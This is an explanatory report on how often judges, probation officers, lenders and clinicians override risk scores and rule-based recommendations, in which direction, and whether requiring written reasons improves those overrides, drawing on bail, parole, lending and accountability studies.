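# Overriding risk tools: how often people do it, in which direction, and whether written reasons help

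## What an override is and how it is counted

Courts, child-protection agencies, hospitals and banks often use a rule or a risk score to help make decisions about individual people. The score estimates how likely some harm is, such as a missed court date or an unpaid loan, and a rule turns the score into a suggested action. Most of these institutions let a person make the final decision, and that person may depart from the suggestion, which is called an override. Researchers have measured how often people override, in which direction, and with what results. Some institutions also require a written reason for each override, hoping for fewer or better ones. Companies that develop AI systems similarly keep the freedom to depart from their own safety policies.

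A New Jersey bail case illustrates most of the elements of an override. Juan Molchor and Jose Rios were charged with aggravated assault and criminal mischief after, according to the police, they attacked an acquaintance with beer bottles at a party and damaged two cars as they left. Court staff scored both men with the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history. Each man scored 1 out of 6 for the risk of missing court, the lowest possible score, and 2 out of 6 for the risk of new criminal activity. The staff recommended releasing both with monthly reporting, but the judge detained them. The only written finding on each order was: "Particular circumstances, specifically, defendant is an illegal alien." An appeals court reversed the orders, and the New Jersey Supreme Court agreed in *State v. Oscar Lopez-Carrera* (2021),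 because state law lets judges detain defendants who may choose not to appear, whereas deportation is not the defendant's choice.

The recommendation here was release with monthly reporting. A recommendation is the action that a rule, score or guideline points to in a given case, and an override is a decision in that case that departs from it. Overrides are measured against the recommendation, which can differ from what the score alone would suggest. In the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. C.W.* (2017), a 20-year-old accused of attempting to sexually assault a child had the same low scores as Molchor and Rios, 1 and 2, but the recommendation on his sheet was "Release Not Recommended". Defense lawyers argued that the charge alone had triggered it. The judge overrode the recommendation and released him to home detention with electronic monitoring, apparently giving weight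 to the low scores.

Even this was ambiguous, because the sheet also listed the conditions to impose "if released", and a reader could think that detention and release were both acceptable. Court administrators later explained that detention had been the preferred option, and they removed the part about release.

### Two directions

An override is protective if it is more cautious than the tool's recommendation about the harm the tool predicts, and permissive if it is less cautious. The judge in Molchor and Rios's case made two protective overrides, and the judge in C.W.'s case made a permissive one.

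| Setting | Harm predicted | Protective override | Permissive override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Missed court date or new arrest | Detaining a defendant despite a recommendation to release | Releasing a defendant despite a recommendation to detain |
| Child-abuse hotline | Harm to the child | Investigating a call when the recommendation is to screen it out | Screening out a call when the recommendation is to investigate |
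| Drug alerts | Injury from a prescription | Withholding a drug that set off no alert | Prescribing a drug despite the alert |
| Lending | Unpaid loan | Declining an applicant who passes the cut-off ("high-side override") | Approving an applicant who fails the cut-off ("low-side override") |

The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), a US bank regulator's guide for its examiners, uses the lenders' terms in text that dates from 2007. The terms describe which side of the cut-off the applicant's score falls on, and they make sense only when a high score means a safe borrower. Economists who study bail tend to write "harsh" and "lenient" instead.

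"Protective" describes the direction of an override and doesn't imply that the override was a good decision. Detaining a defendant who would have come back to court takes away that person's liberty and protects nobody, and withholding a useful drug can hurt a patient. Drug software issues an alert only when it detects a problem, so a doctor who withholds a drug that set off no alert has nothing to override and usually leaves no record in the log. An override rate for drug alerts is therefore nearly always a rate of permissive overrides.

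### Rates and counts

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of cases with a recommendation. It depends heavily on which cases are included in the denominator. In a hypothetical court with 1,000 defendants, the recommendation is release for 850 and detention for 150.

| Recommendation | Cases | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 850 | 85 detained | 10% |
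| Detain | 150 | 60 released | 40% |
| Both | 1,000 | 145 | 14.5% |

These judges look lenient by rate, since they reject a recommendation to detain four times as often as a recommendation to release. But most of their overrides (85 of 145, or 59%) are protective, because release recommendations are so much more common. The judges detain 175 people (those 85, plus the 90 whose detention recommendations they followed), while following every recommendation would have meant detaining 150.

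A court's reported override rate can depend heavily on which recommendations are counted. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports that judges in a large mid-Atlantic city overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations, or 18% of all recommendations.

The number of overrides depends partly on how outcomes are classified. Angelova and colleagues sort every outcome into released or detained, and they count defendants who fail to pay money bail as detained. A judge who sets bail higher than the defendant can pay therefore counts as having overridden a release recommendation, even if the judge did not mean to keep that person in jail. A judge who drops a recommended check-in but still releases the defendant does not count as having overridden the tool.

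In the same city, a pretrial officer could add a recommendation to the algorithm's. One sheet shows a defendant with scores of 4 and 5 out of 6, an algorithmic recommendation of release with in-person reporting, and below it a harsher recommendation from an officer. A judge who followed the officer would count as overriding the algorithm.

Some banks have staff review applications by hand when the score falls within a set band. If the scoring system makes no recommendation in that band, those cases do not belong in the denominator of the override rate. But the FDIC manual describes an approval after manual review as a low-side override when the applicant had failed the system's criteria, so two banks with identical lending could report different override rates depending on how they describe the band.

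### Disagreeing with the cut-off or with the ranking

A risk score mostly ranks people. The scoring chapter of the FDIC's manual for examiners (2024) explains that a bank then picks a cut-off based on how much loss it will tolerate in exchange for more customers. Courts face the same choice, and data cannot settle how many needless detentions are justified to prevent one crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, calls the choice normative rather than empirical.

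Threshold disagreement means accepting the tool's ranking but wanting a different cutoff. Suppose the tool recommends detention at a score of 6 or higher and release below that, and one judge would rather detain everyone from 5 up. That judge overrides the release recommendation for every defendant with a 5 and for nobody with a lower score. Ranking disagreement is the belief that the tool ranked a case wrongly relative to others. If risk is the only concern, a judge who detains a defendant with a 2 and releases one with a 6 must think the tool put the two in the wrong order.

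An institution can respond to a threshold disagreement by moving the cut-off or by telling the judge that judges have no authority to move it. Outcomes can't prove the judge wrong, because the judge has chosen to accept more detention in exchange for fewer missed court dates. A ranking disagreement involves a factual claim, so outcomes can be evidence for or against it.

Angelova and colleagues separate the two by holding the release rate fixed. Say a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants. The comparison is with the 80 who have the lowest risk scores. Write *M<sub>j</sub>* for the share of the judge's released defendants who miss court or get arrested again, and *M<sub>s(j)</sub>* for the share who would do so if the algorithm chose the same number of people to release. The measure is the difference:

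Δ = *M<sub>j</sub>* − *M<sub>s(j)</sub>*

If a judge only wants a different cut-off, the judge releases the same 80 people as the algorithm would, and Δ is zero. If the judge's figure is 20% and the algorithm's is 17%, Δ is +3 percentage points, and the judge's ranking has made outcomes worse. A negative Δ means the judge sees something the algorithm doesn't account for.

That something may be a better weighting of facts the tool already uses, or it may be private information, meaning what the decision-maker knows about a case that the tool does not use. Private information need not be secret, and is often printed on the same sheet as the score, for example a note that the defendant is homeless. C.W. had spent time in a juvenile facility, under a three-year sentence imposed after he violated probation for an earlier sexual offense, but none of the tool's nine factors covered juvenile history.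 *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives unusual cases like this, along with plain errors in the data, as a reason to let people override the tool.

Private information can also be worthless. Angelova and colleagues mention research on whether the local football team's results that week affect judges. A judge may have this information when the tool doesn't, but the result predicts nothing about the defendant.

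It is often hard to tell from a single decision which kind of disagreement led to it. Molchor and Rios had such low scores that a judge who was only applying a stricter cut-off would have had to detain nearly everybody. The judge said both men would probably have been released if not for their immigration status. This suggests private information, but also a different aim, because the judge counted deportation before trial as a failure to appear and the law did not. In the data, such an override can look like a bad prediction when the decision-maker was trying to prevent a different outcome.

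### Outcomes that nobody sees

It is hard to check whether an override was right because outcomes are seen only for some decisions, a problem called selective observation. In bail, only released defendants can miss a court date or commit a new offense outside jail. In the invented court from earlier, the judges released 60 people against the recommendation, and the court will eventually know how many of them failed to return. The judges also detained 85 people whom the tool would have released, and nobody will ever know what those people would have done if released.

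Estimating the figure for the 85 from similar people assumes that the judges picked the 85 more or less at random. Suppose 15% of the 765 defendants released in line with the recommendation got into trouble. If the judges picked the 85 well, using facts the score leaves out, the true figure for the 85 is higher than 15%, but whether they picked well is what is in dispute. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the selective label problem.

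Researchers can't observe whether detained defendants would have misbehaved if released, and assumptions about this can determine a study's result. When Angelova and colleagues assumed first that none of them would have misbehaved and then that all of them would have, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%. To avoid relying on either assumption, they used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, which let them estimate how defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved from similar defendants released by lenient ones.

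Banks have had the same gap in their data for decades, because a declined applicant never gets the chance to repay. Lending to these applicants just to find out would cost too much, so modelers guess how they would have performed, a procedure the FDIC manual calls "reject inferencing". Both judges and lenders can see when a permissive override goes wrong, because the arrest or default is recorded, but they have no record of which protective overrides were mistaken.

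### Forms of documented reason

A documented reason is a justification that someone records when they override a risk tool. It can be a spoken remark that ends up in a transcript, a code picked from a list, a few lines of free text, a form signed by a supervisor, or a published statement. Different people read each type.

The judge in C.W.'s case first gave reasons aloud, mentioning the defendant's ties to the area, his job prospects and his lack of an adult sentence. The written order only referred back to the hearing. New Jersey law requires a judge who releases someone against the recommendation to explain why in the release document itself. (In the 1970s, US federal parole guidelines imposed a similar duty to write down reasons for departures.) When the prosecution sought to appeal, the New Jersey Appellate Division ordered a written statement and received it two days later. The statement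 cited the low scores again but didn't mention the recommendation that the judge had rejected. The appeals court sent the case back for reconsideration, partly because of that omission.

The length of a free-text reason is a poor guide to whether it helps a reviewer. The reason on Molchor's and Rios's detention orders was only one line, but the appeals court could see from it exactly what the judge had relied on and could reverse on that basis.

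A loan officer who overrides a score might choose a reason code from a menu, such as "recent bankruptcy" or "existing customer". A manager can then count how often each code is used, but the code doesn't show whether the reason was true of the applicant. The Office of Thrift Supervision's *Examination Handbook* (2007) told examiners to request the number of high-side and low-side overrides of each type. FDIC examiners check that managers read the override reports and track how the resulting accounts perform.

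In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, a pretrial officer who wanted to recommend an override needed approval from a supervisor, who could refuse before the recommendation reached the judge. The judge could depart from the algorithm for any reason, without anyone's approval.

Published statements, such as court opinions or a company's public explanation for departing from its own policy, go to people outside the institution. Most of those readers cannot reverse the decision, but they can compare the explanation with the text of the policy.

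## When an override helps, and what a required reason could change

An override can correct a wrong recommendation or replace a correct one with a mistake. Whether overriding makes sense depends on how likely the recommendation is to be wrong in that case and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The break-even condition

Suppose there are only two options, such as release and detention, so that whenever the recommendation is wrong, the override is right. Let *p* be the chance that the rule is wrong in a particular case. Leaving the rule's error in place costs *C<sub>1</sub>*, and a mistaken override costs *C<sub>2</sub>*. Following the rule then has an expected cost of *p* × *C<sub>1</sub>*, and overriding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C<sub>2</sub>*. Overriding is cheaper on average when *p* × *C<sub>1</sub>* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C<sub>2</sub>*, which rearranges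 to:

*p* > *C<sub>2</sub>* / (*C<sub>1</sub>* + *C<sub>2</sub>*)

Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may or may not be ill. It goes back to Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. *B* corresponds to *C<sub>1</sub>* and *H* to *C<sub>2</sub>*.

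If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overrides help only when more than half of them are right. If a rule is right in 80% of 1,000 cases and someone overrides it in 100 cases picked at random, on average 20 of those overrides fix an error and 80 create one, so the total number of errors rises from 200 to 260. A person who gets 35 of the 100 overrides right finds the rule's errors at almost twice the chance rate but still adds 30 errors overall.

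For an override to help, the decision-maker usually needs to know something that makes this case very different from others with the same score. The standard example is a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the movies, applied to a person who has just broken a leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare, and anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. But the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl wrote that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'", in a passage quoted by CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on research papers.

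The threshold for overriding changes a lot when one error is much worse than the other. Suppose a harmful release is nine times as bad as a needless detention. For a protective override, *C<sub>1</sub>* is 9 and *C<sub>2</sub>* is 1, so the judge should detain whenever the chance that the release recommendation is wrong exceeds 10%. For a permissive override, the two values swap, so the judge should release only when the chance that the detention recommendation is wrong exceeds 90%.

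If a harmful release counts as nine times as bad as a needless detention, even random protective overrides can help. If all 1,000 recommendations in the example were for release, 100 random detentions would prevent 20 harmful releases, with a weight of 180, and cause 80 needless detentions, with a weight of 80. But by the same arithmetic, detaining all 1,000 people would be better still, so the rule's cut-off is too high for anyone who accepts the 9-to-1 ratio (a threshold disagreement). Once the cut-off moves to 10%, and assuming the score is accurate, everyone the tool would release has an estimated risk below 10%. A protective override then helps only if the decision-maker has information that the score lacks and that raises the person's risk above 10%.

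Djulbegovic and colleagues let the ratio depend on the decision-maker's values. Their example is blood thinners, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding. A patient who minds the bleeding twice as much as the clot has a treatment threshold twice as high as that of a patient who minds them equally.

### Fewer overrides, or better ones

Requiring staff to give reasons could help by reducing good and bad overrides alike, or by removing mostly the bad ones. Suppose staff make 100 overrides, 40 of them right, and the total falls to 50 after the institution starts asking for reasons. The table shows the net benefit compared with never overriding, first with both kinds of error weighted equally and then for protective overrides at the 9-to-1 ratio.

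| | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Net benefit, equal costs | Net benefit, 9-to-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 40 | 60 | −20 | +300 |
| Fewer only | 50 | 20 | 30 | −10 | +150 |
| Fewer and better | 50 | 30 | 20 | +10 | +250 |

When both kinds of error count equally, halving the number of overrides halves the damage, even though the remaining overrides are no better than before. An institution whose staff override badly can therefore gain from anything that makes overriding a nuisance. It would gain more by banning overrides, which would bring the −20 to zero. The overrides are worth having only in the last row.

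At 9-to-1, the original 100 overrides give the best result, even though the remaining 50 are right more often. The 50 that disappeared between the first row and the last included 10 correct ones, a success rate of 20%. That is well below the 50% needed when both errors count equally but above the 10% needed at 9-to-1, so dropping them helped in the first case and hurt in the second. A fall in the override rate, or even a rise in the share of overrides that are right, therefore doesn't show whether requiring a reason helped.

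A higher share of correct overrides also doesn't prove that people have become better judges. Someone who already knows which of their overrides are least likely to be correct can drop those first when a written reason is required. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, make this point about intelligence analysts who must decide which countries are building nuclear weapons. Three equally skilled analysts can produce very different mixtures of false alarms and missed weapons programs because each demands a different amount of evidence. Tetlock and Mellers argue that an accountability system can only change this mixture unless it changes what information analysts use or how they process it.

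### Four ways a reason might work

The simplest way a required reason could change overrides is by adding effort. Writing takes time, and a busy person may follow the recommendation to avoid it. If this is all that happens, overrides should fall most where the form is longest and the staff are busiest, and it shouldn't matter whether anyone reads the reasons. Correct overrides should disappear along with mistaken ones, except where people already know which of their overrides are weak. The added effort also only discourages overrides, because institutions normally ask for a reason to depart from a recommendation but not to follow it.

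Requiring a reason could also help by making doctors check their own thinking. A doctor who has to finish the sentence "I am overriding this because" may notice that they have no good reason. This should mainly remove the worst overrides, and it should work even if nobody reads the reason, but only if the doctor writes it before deciding.

An experiment with students gives some support to self-checking. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students in a data science course drafted a short research proposal and then received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. All 129 students in the comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and a random half also had to write a reason each time. Students accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions without writing reasons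 and 41% when they had to write them. They accepted 81% of the sound suggestions without reasons and 86% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

The override rate, meaning the share of suggestions the students rejected, rose from about 27% to about 37%, and the share of overrides that were right rose from roughly 65% to 81%. The effort of writing a reason can't easily explain this result, since accepting a suggestion also required one. Fear of a critical reader probably played little part, because the students answered anonymously, though they expected a class discussion afterwards.

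Many of the reasons were still poor. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments like "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary". Those rejections were correct, so people can give a lazy reason for a good decision. The experiment was also quite different from a courtroom or a clinic, because half of the suggestions were bad by design and wrong answers hurt nobody.

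An expected reader is another possible influence. A loan officer who knows that a manager will read the explanation may drop an override that would look foolish on paper. The effect should then depend on who reads and what they want, and it should fade if staff learn that nobody reads at all. (In one trial, doctors' justifications for antibiotics went into the patient's record, where colleagues could see them.)

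Finally, reasons leave a record that the institution can learn from. If overrides coded "existing customer" usually end in repayment, the bank can add existing-customer status to its score. If they usually end in default, it can tell staff to stop overriding for that reason. If reasons help in this way, decisions should not change on the day the requirement starts, and should change later only if someone matches the reasons to outcomes. Feedback can work quickly. Tetlock and Mellers cite evidence that a single round substantially improves the match between people's stated confidence and their accuracy. In bail, selective observation limits this learning to the people whom judges released.

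### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

Requiring written reasons may help less than hoped, because people may decide on instinct and then look for an explanation that will be accepted. If so, the requirement would produce fluent explanations without changing decisions, except where people skip an override to avoid writing a reason. It might even make decisions worse, since someone who has just defended a decision in writing may be slower to reconsider it.

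The best-known experiment on this found both self-criticism and rationalization, depending on when people stated their position. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to defend their views to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, described as conservative, or did not describe. Half wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half wrote them afterwards. Coders scored the thoughts from 1, for a one-sided view, to 7, for a view that recognized competing considerations and connected them.

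Having to answer to someone made people more self-critical before they committed to a position and more one-sided afterwards. Among people who wrote before stating a position, those expecting a partner with unknown views averaged 2.05, against 1.56 for those who expected no discussion. Among people who had already stated a position, those expecting the unknown partner averaged 1.39, against 1.64 for those who expected no discussion. People who wrote first and knew their partner's politics shifted their stated views towards the partner's.

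The differences are small on a seven-point scale, and complex thoughts about capital punishment aren't the same as accurate predictions about a defendant. Still, the timing result matters for how an institution designs its form. If the box for a reason opens only after someone has clicked "override", people fill it in at a point when, on this evidence, they mostly defend themselves. The judge in C.W.'s case wrote a statement even later than that.

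### When accountability improves judgment

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify oneself. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that it can reduce biases, leave them unchanged or make them worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017), a magazine for US federal managers, that for accountability to help, people need to expect questions from an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and they must not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done. He said most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

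Many workplaces don't meet the condition about unknown views. If staff know that their supervisor likes people to follow the tool, the easy response is to follow it, which reduces the number of overrides without improving them. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead them to stress information their key audience would find acceptable over the most accurate information.

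Whether accountability helps also depends on the kind of error. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* summarizes earlier studies as finding that accountability reduces bias only if it comes before the task, and only if the bias arises because people neglect relevant facts or pay too little attention to how they are deciding. Accountability can't supply knowledge that people lack. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen accept that judging people on how they decide, rather than on outcomes, improves performance in a range of tasks, but they suggest that it may help only where people have to weigh all the available information. That may limit its value for overrides, because a good override often depends on one decisive fact. Tetlock and Mellers list, among the harms of accountability, that it can make people more easily distracted by facts of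 little predictive value. A judge who tries to look thorough may consider a few weak reasons and reject a strong recommendation because of them.

Later work is somewhat more encouraging, though the results are mixed. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a review of 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016, found many desirable effects on decisions and behavior. But 83% of this research took place in laboratories and 73% used student samples, and according to the review, the findings don't always carry over to public administration. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, reports an experiment that included professional regulators, in which accountability improved their recall of information and kept them from giving too much weight to whatever they had read last. However, *Testing Education and Accountability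 as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found no significant improvement in people's moral judgments, whether they had to answer for their reasoning or for the result.

### Blame

The break-even formula counts the harm to everyone affected, but decision-makers also consider their own careers. Because only mistaken releases come to light, the victim, the press and colleagues can blame a judge for a release that ends in a violent crime, but nobody can blame the judge for a particular needless detention. This blame asymmetry makes caution safer for the decision-maker, even when it does more harm overall. Intelligence agencies face a similar asymmetry. Tetlock and Mellers observe that people have little patience for a missed attack, even if 99% of an agency's reports were right.

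Angelova and colleagues found that bail judges whose overrides did worse than the algorithm became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release. Hearing such a case had no detectable effect on misconduct at a given release rate. Fear of blame could explain the added detentions, but so could a vivid memory that makes such crimes seem more common. The second explanation is closer to the researchers' own.

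People may also get more blame for a mistake if they departed from a recommendation to make it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models this as an extra personal cost of being wrong after an override, and shows that it makes people follow recommendations too closely. The proposed remedies are to make recommendations less conservative and to withhold them where the algorithm is least certain. (Albright's liability model of bail also starts from the idea that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge faces.)

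These two kinds of blame combine differently in each direction. Suppose that a harmful release and a needless detention are equally bad, with a cost of 1 each. Add 1 for the blame that follows any harmful release, and another 1 for any mistake made by overriding. The formula then gives the chance of error in the recommendation above which a self-interested judge would override:

| Costs that the judge considers | Protective override | Permissive override |
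|---|---|---|
| Only the harm itself | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Harm, plus blame for harmful releases | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Harm, plus both kinds of blame | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Blame for departing from the tool cancels a judge's excess caution when the judge considers a protective override, and adds to it when the judge considers a permissive one. Requiring a written reason could have this effect, because it puts the judge's name to the departure. But if a respectable explanation on file protects the judge when things go wrong, the requirement would make overriding safer for the judge, and the override rate might rise.

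## How often judges and corrections staff override risk tools

### Parole and sentencing guidelines

An early record of overrides comes from the US Board of Parole, which decided when federal prisoners could leave prison before their sentences ended. By the end of 1973, its officials across the country were using a grid that combined the severity of the offense with the prisoner's prospects on parole, scored from nine background facts. Each cell gave a customary range of months to serve. An adult car thief with very good prospects would normally serve 12 to 16 months, and an extortionist with poor prospects 55 to 65. Officials could go outside the range if they stated their reasons in writing.

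In 5,993 initial parole hearings held between January and June 1975, officials went outside the guideline range 16.2% of the time, slightly more often below it (8.7%) than above it (7.5%) (Hoffman, 1975, *Federal Parole Guidelines*). Officials had no choice in some of these cases, because the Board couldn't release anyone before a minimum sentence set by a judge or hold anyone past the maximum. Hoffman counted those decisions as within the guidelines, so the rate was higher among cases where officials had a choice. Officials could also respond to an aggravating detail by raising the severity grade, which moved the prisoner to a different range. A decision inside the new range didn't count as a departure.

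Officials had to give reasons for departures throughout the period the figures cover, so the figures can't show whether that rule kept the rate down. They also don't include what happened to the prisoners afterwards. Some departures had little to do with risk. For example, officials went below the range for prisoners with serious medical problems or those who had already served time in state custody.

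Congress wrote the requirement into law in 1976 and turned the Board into the US Parole Commission, with a national board to hear appeals. The government's audit office, GAO, found that the appeals board reversed about 27% of regional commissioners' decisions between fiscal years 1978 and 1980. But its auditors reviewed 200 appealed cases and found no sign that the regional commissioners had misapplied the guidelines or used unsound judgment. The appeals board may simply have weighed the same facts differently.

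Virginia was the first state to include a risk score in its sentencing guidelines, to identify drug and property offenders who could be given a sentence other than incarceration. In 2016, 46% of the offenders who qualified for the assessment scored as low risk. Judges gave alternative sentences to 42% of this group and overrode the recommendation for the other 58%. All of these overrides were toward harsher sentences, because the score favored leniency for everyone in the group.

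Rates varied widely between individual judges and between judicial circuits, partly because alternatives to prison were easier to find in some places than in others. A strong majority of Virginia judges who answered a survey said their area lacked adequate alternatives, and alternative sentences were more common where treatment was easier to find. A judge may accept both the ranking and the cut-off and still have nowhere to send the offender. Other judges, including one who likened the score to consulting a psychic, saw no value in it.

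### Bail in New York City

New York City has one of the largest records of bail recommendations and decisions. Before a defendant's first court appearance, staff of a nonprofit agency score the person's likelihood of returning to court from 0 to 25, where 25 is the most likely. The judge then sees one of three recommendations: for release without conditions, against it, or "consider all options". *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compares the recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The recommendation was for release without conditions in 88% of cases and against it in 9%. The remaining 4% or so fell in the middle category, which a judge cannot override because it permits any decision.

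| Most serious charge | Override rate when the recommendation was release | Override rate when the recommendation was against release |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 70% | 4% |
| Nonviolent felony | 49% | 11% |
| Misdemeanor | 17% | 25% |

In New York felony cases, the great majority of overrides were stricter than the tool's recommendation. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges rejected detention recommendations far more often than release recommendations. But the two studies define overrides differently. In the New York study, ordering supervision, such as regular check-ins, counts as an override if the tool recommended unconditional release. Angelova and colleagues would count that defendant as released. If only bail and detention count as overrides, the New York rate for violent felonies falls from 70% to 41%.

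Judges seem to have given the charge much more weight than the score. They released 39% of violent-felony defendants with the top score of 25, but more than 70% of misdemeanor defendants with a 19 or 20, the lowest scores that always lead to a release recommendation. Among violent felonies, they followed 48% of release recommendations in assault cases and 11% in firearm and weapons cases. If the only question is who will return to court, judges and the tool ranked defendants differently, and the evidence is against the judges' ranking. Statewide research found that people charged with violent felonies were more likely to return than others, as were people charged with felony weapons offenses.

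The judges may have been thinking about the risk of violence, and a score that predicts missed court dates does little to reassure a judge who is worried about a shooting. New York law doesn't let judges set bail because they think someone is dangerous, but it does require them to consider any history of using or possessing firearms and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm.

Goh and colleagues conclude that judges gave too much weight to past warrants, convictions and unstable housing, which the score already includes. They point out that 90% of the people who had a release recommendation and were free before trial came to every court date. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it leaves out the people whom judges kept in jail.

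Override rates differed by race and borough. The tool recommended release for 77% or 78% of Black, Hispanic and white defendants charged with violent felonies, but judges followed the recommendation for 43% of white defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 26% of Black defendants. Controlling for charge, criminal history, housing and other factors reduced the gap between Black and white defendants from 17 percentage points to 9. In nonviolent felony cases, judges followed 72% of release recommendations in the Bronx, compared with 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. Older research suggests that prosecutors' requests strongly influence judges, so some of the variation between boroughs may come from the policies of each district attorney.

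Nobody knows how many of these judges looked at the score, and even a judge who never read it is counted as agreeing or disagreeing with it. The rates therefore fairly describe how often decisions differ from recommendations, but they are poor evidence of what judges think of the tool.

A federal judge found that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial office's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025) found that departures from the Public Safety Assessment were common in 330 observations of detention hearings in one New Jersey courtroom. Those hearings take place only when a prosecutor asks for detention, so a rate based on them wouldn't apply to the state's defendants in general. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

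### Probation, prisons and juvenile justice

Probation officers override less often than judges, and almost always in the more cautious direction. US federal probation officers supervise people released from prison or sentenced to probation instead. They score each person with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which assigns one of four risk levels, from low to high. The level determines how closely the officer supervises the person. Officers can change the level if a supervisor approves.

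*Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) covers 58,524 first assessments made between August 2012 and December 2013. Officers overrode 9.4% of them, and about 98% of the overrides raised the risk level. Officers lowered the level for six of the 3,356 people whose score placed them at the high level.

About half of these overrides followed one judiciary policy, which recommended starting people convicted of sex offenses at the highest level while the officer looked into the case. As a result, officers overrode the score for 77% of these people.

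The people whom officers raised to the high level had almost exactly the rearrest rates of people who stayed at the level they came from:

| Level given by the score | Rearrested within 12 months, level unchanged | Rearrested within 12 months, raised to high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | n/a |

Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, repeated the analysis with 259,571 people assessed between 2012 and 2017. Officers overrode 10.6% of the assessments, again nearly always to a higher risk level. The study measured prediction by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was later rearrested had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who was not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect prediction.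 For the 27,480 people with overrides, the original levels had an AUC of 0.67 and the officers' levels had an AUC of 0.56.

The AUC fell because officers moved some people much further than others, and the ones they moved furthest were not the ones who got arrested. If officers had simply been more cautious and raised everyone in the group by one level, the ranking of those people would have stayed nearly the same, and so would the AUC.

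The same data allow a rough comparison of overrides with and without a written justification. Officers had to justify a "discretionary" override in writing, but not a "policy" override, which covers listed categories such as sex offenses, severe mental illness and persistent violence.

| Type of override | People | AUC of original levels | AUC after override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary, with written justification | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
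| Policy, sex offense | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other categories | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Discretionary overrides reduced predictive accuracy much less than policy overrides for sex offenses, but the written reasons probably don't explain the difference. Policy moved nearly everyone with a sex offense to the same risk level, so that level could do little to predict which of them would reoffend. The discretionary overrides did no better than the other categories of policy override. Over half of the written reasons cited something the tool already measures, such as drug problems or criminal history, and so counted the same fact twice.

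Some of the rationales weren't about risk. For example, an officer who has to monitor someone's location electronically may raise the level because the case takes more time. Such an override isn't a prediction of risk, but it still lowers the AUC.

Results from other places are similar. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, studied the LS/CMI, a widely used assessment of risk and rehabilitation needs, in Ontario. The 2020 federal study summarizes their results along with those of several others:

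| People assessed | Number | Override rate | Direction | Prediction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario adults (LS/CMI) | 26,150 | 35.1% for sex offenses, 15.1% for others | About 90% raised the level | Worse |
| Canadian adults on probation or out of custody (LS/CMI) | 3,646 | 6.5% | 61% lowered the level | Worse |
| Canadian youths (youth version of the LS/CMI) | 388 | 74% for sex offenses, 41.6% for others | All raised the level | Worse |
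| Ohio youths (state assessment) | 11,008 | 7% | Not given | Slightly worse, possibly by chance |

In the second row, unlike the others, most overrides lowered the risk level. Guay and Parent (2018) found 144 overrides in that group that lowered it and 93 that raised it. Prediction got worse there too, so excessive caution doesn't fully explain why overrides do poorly.

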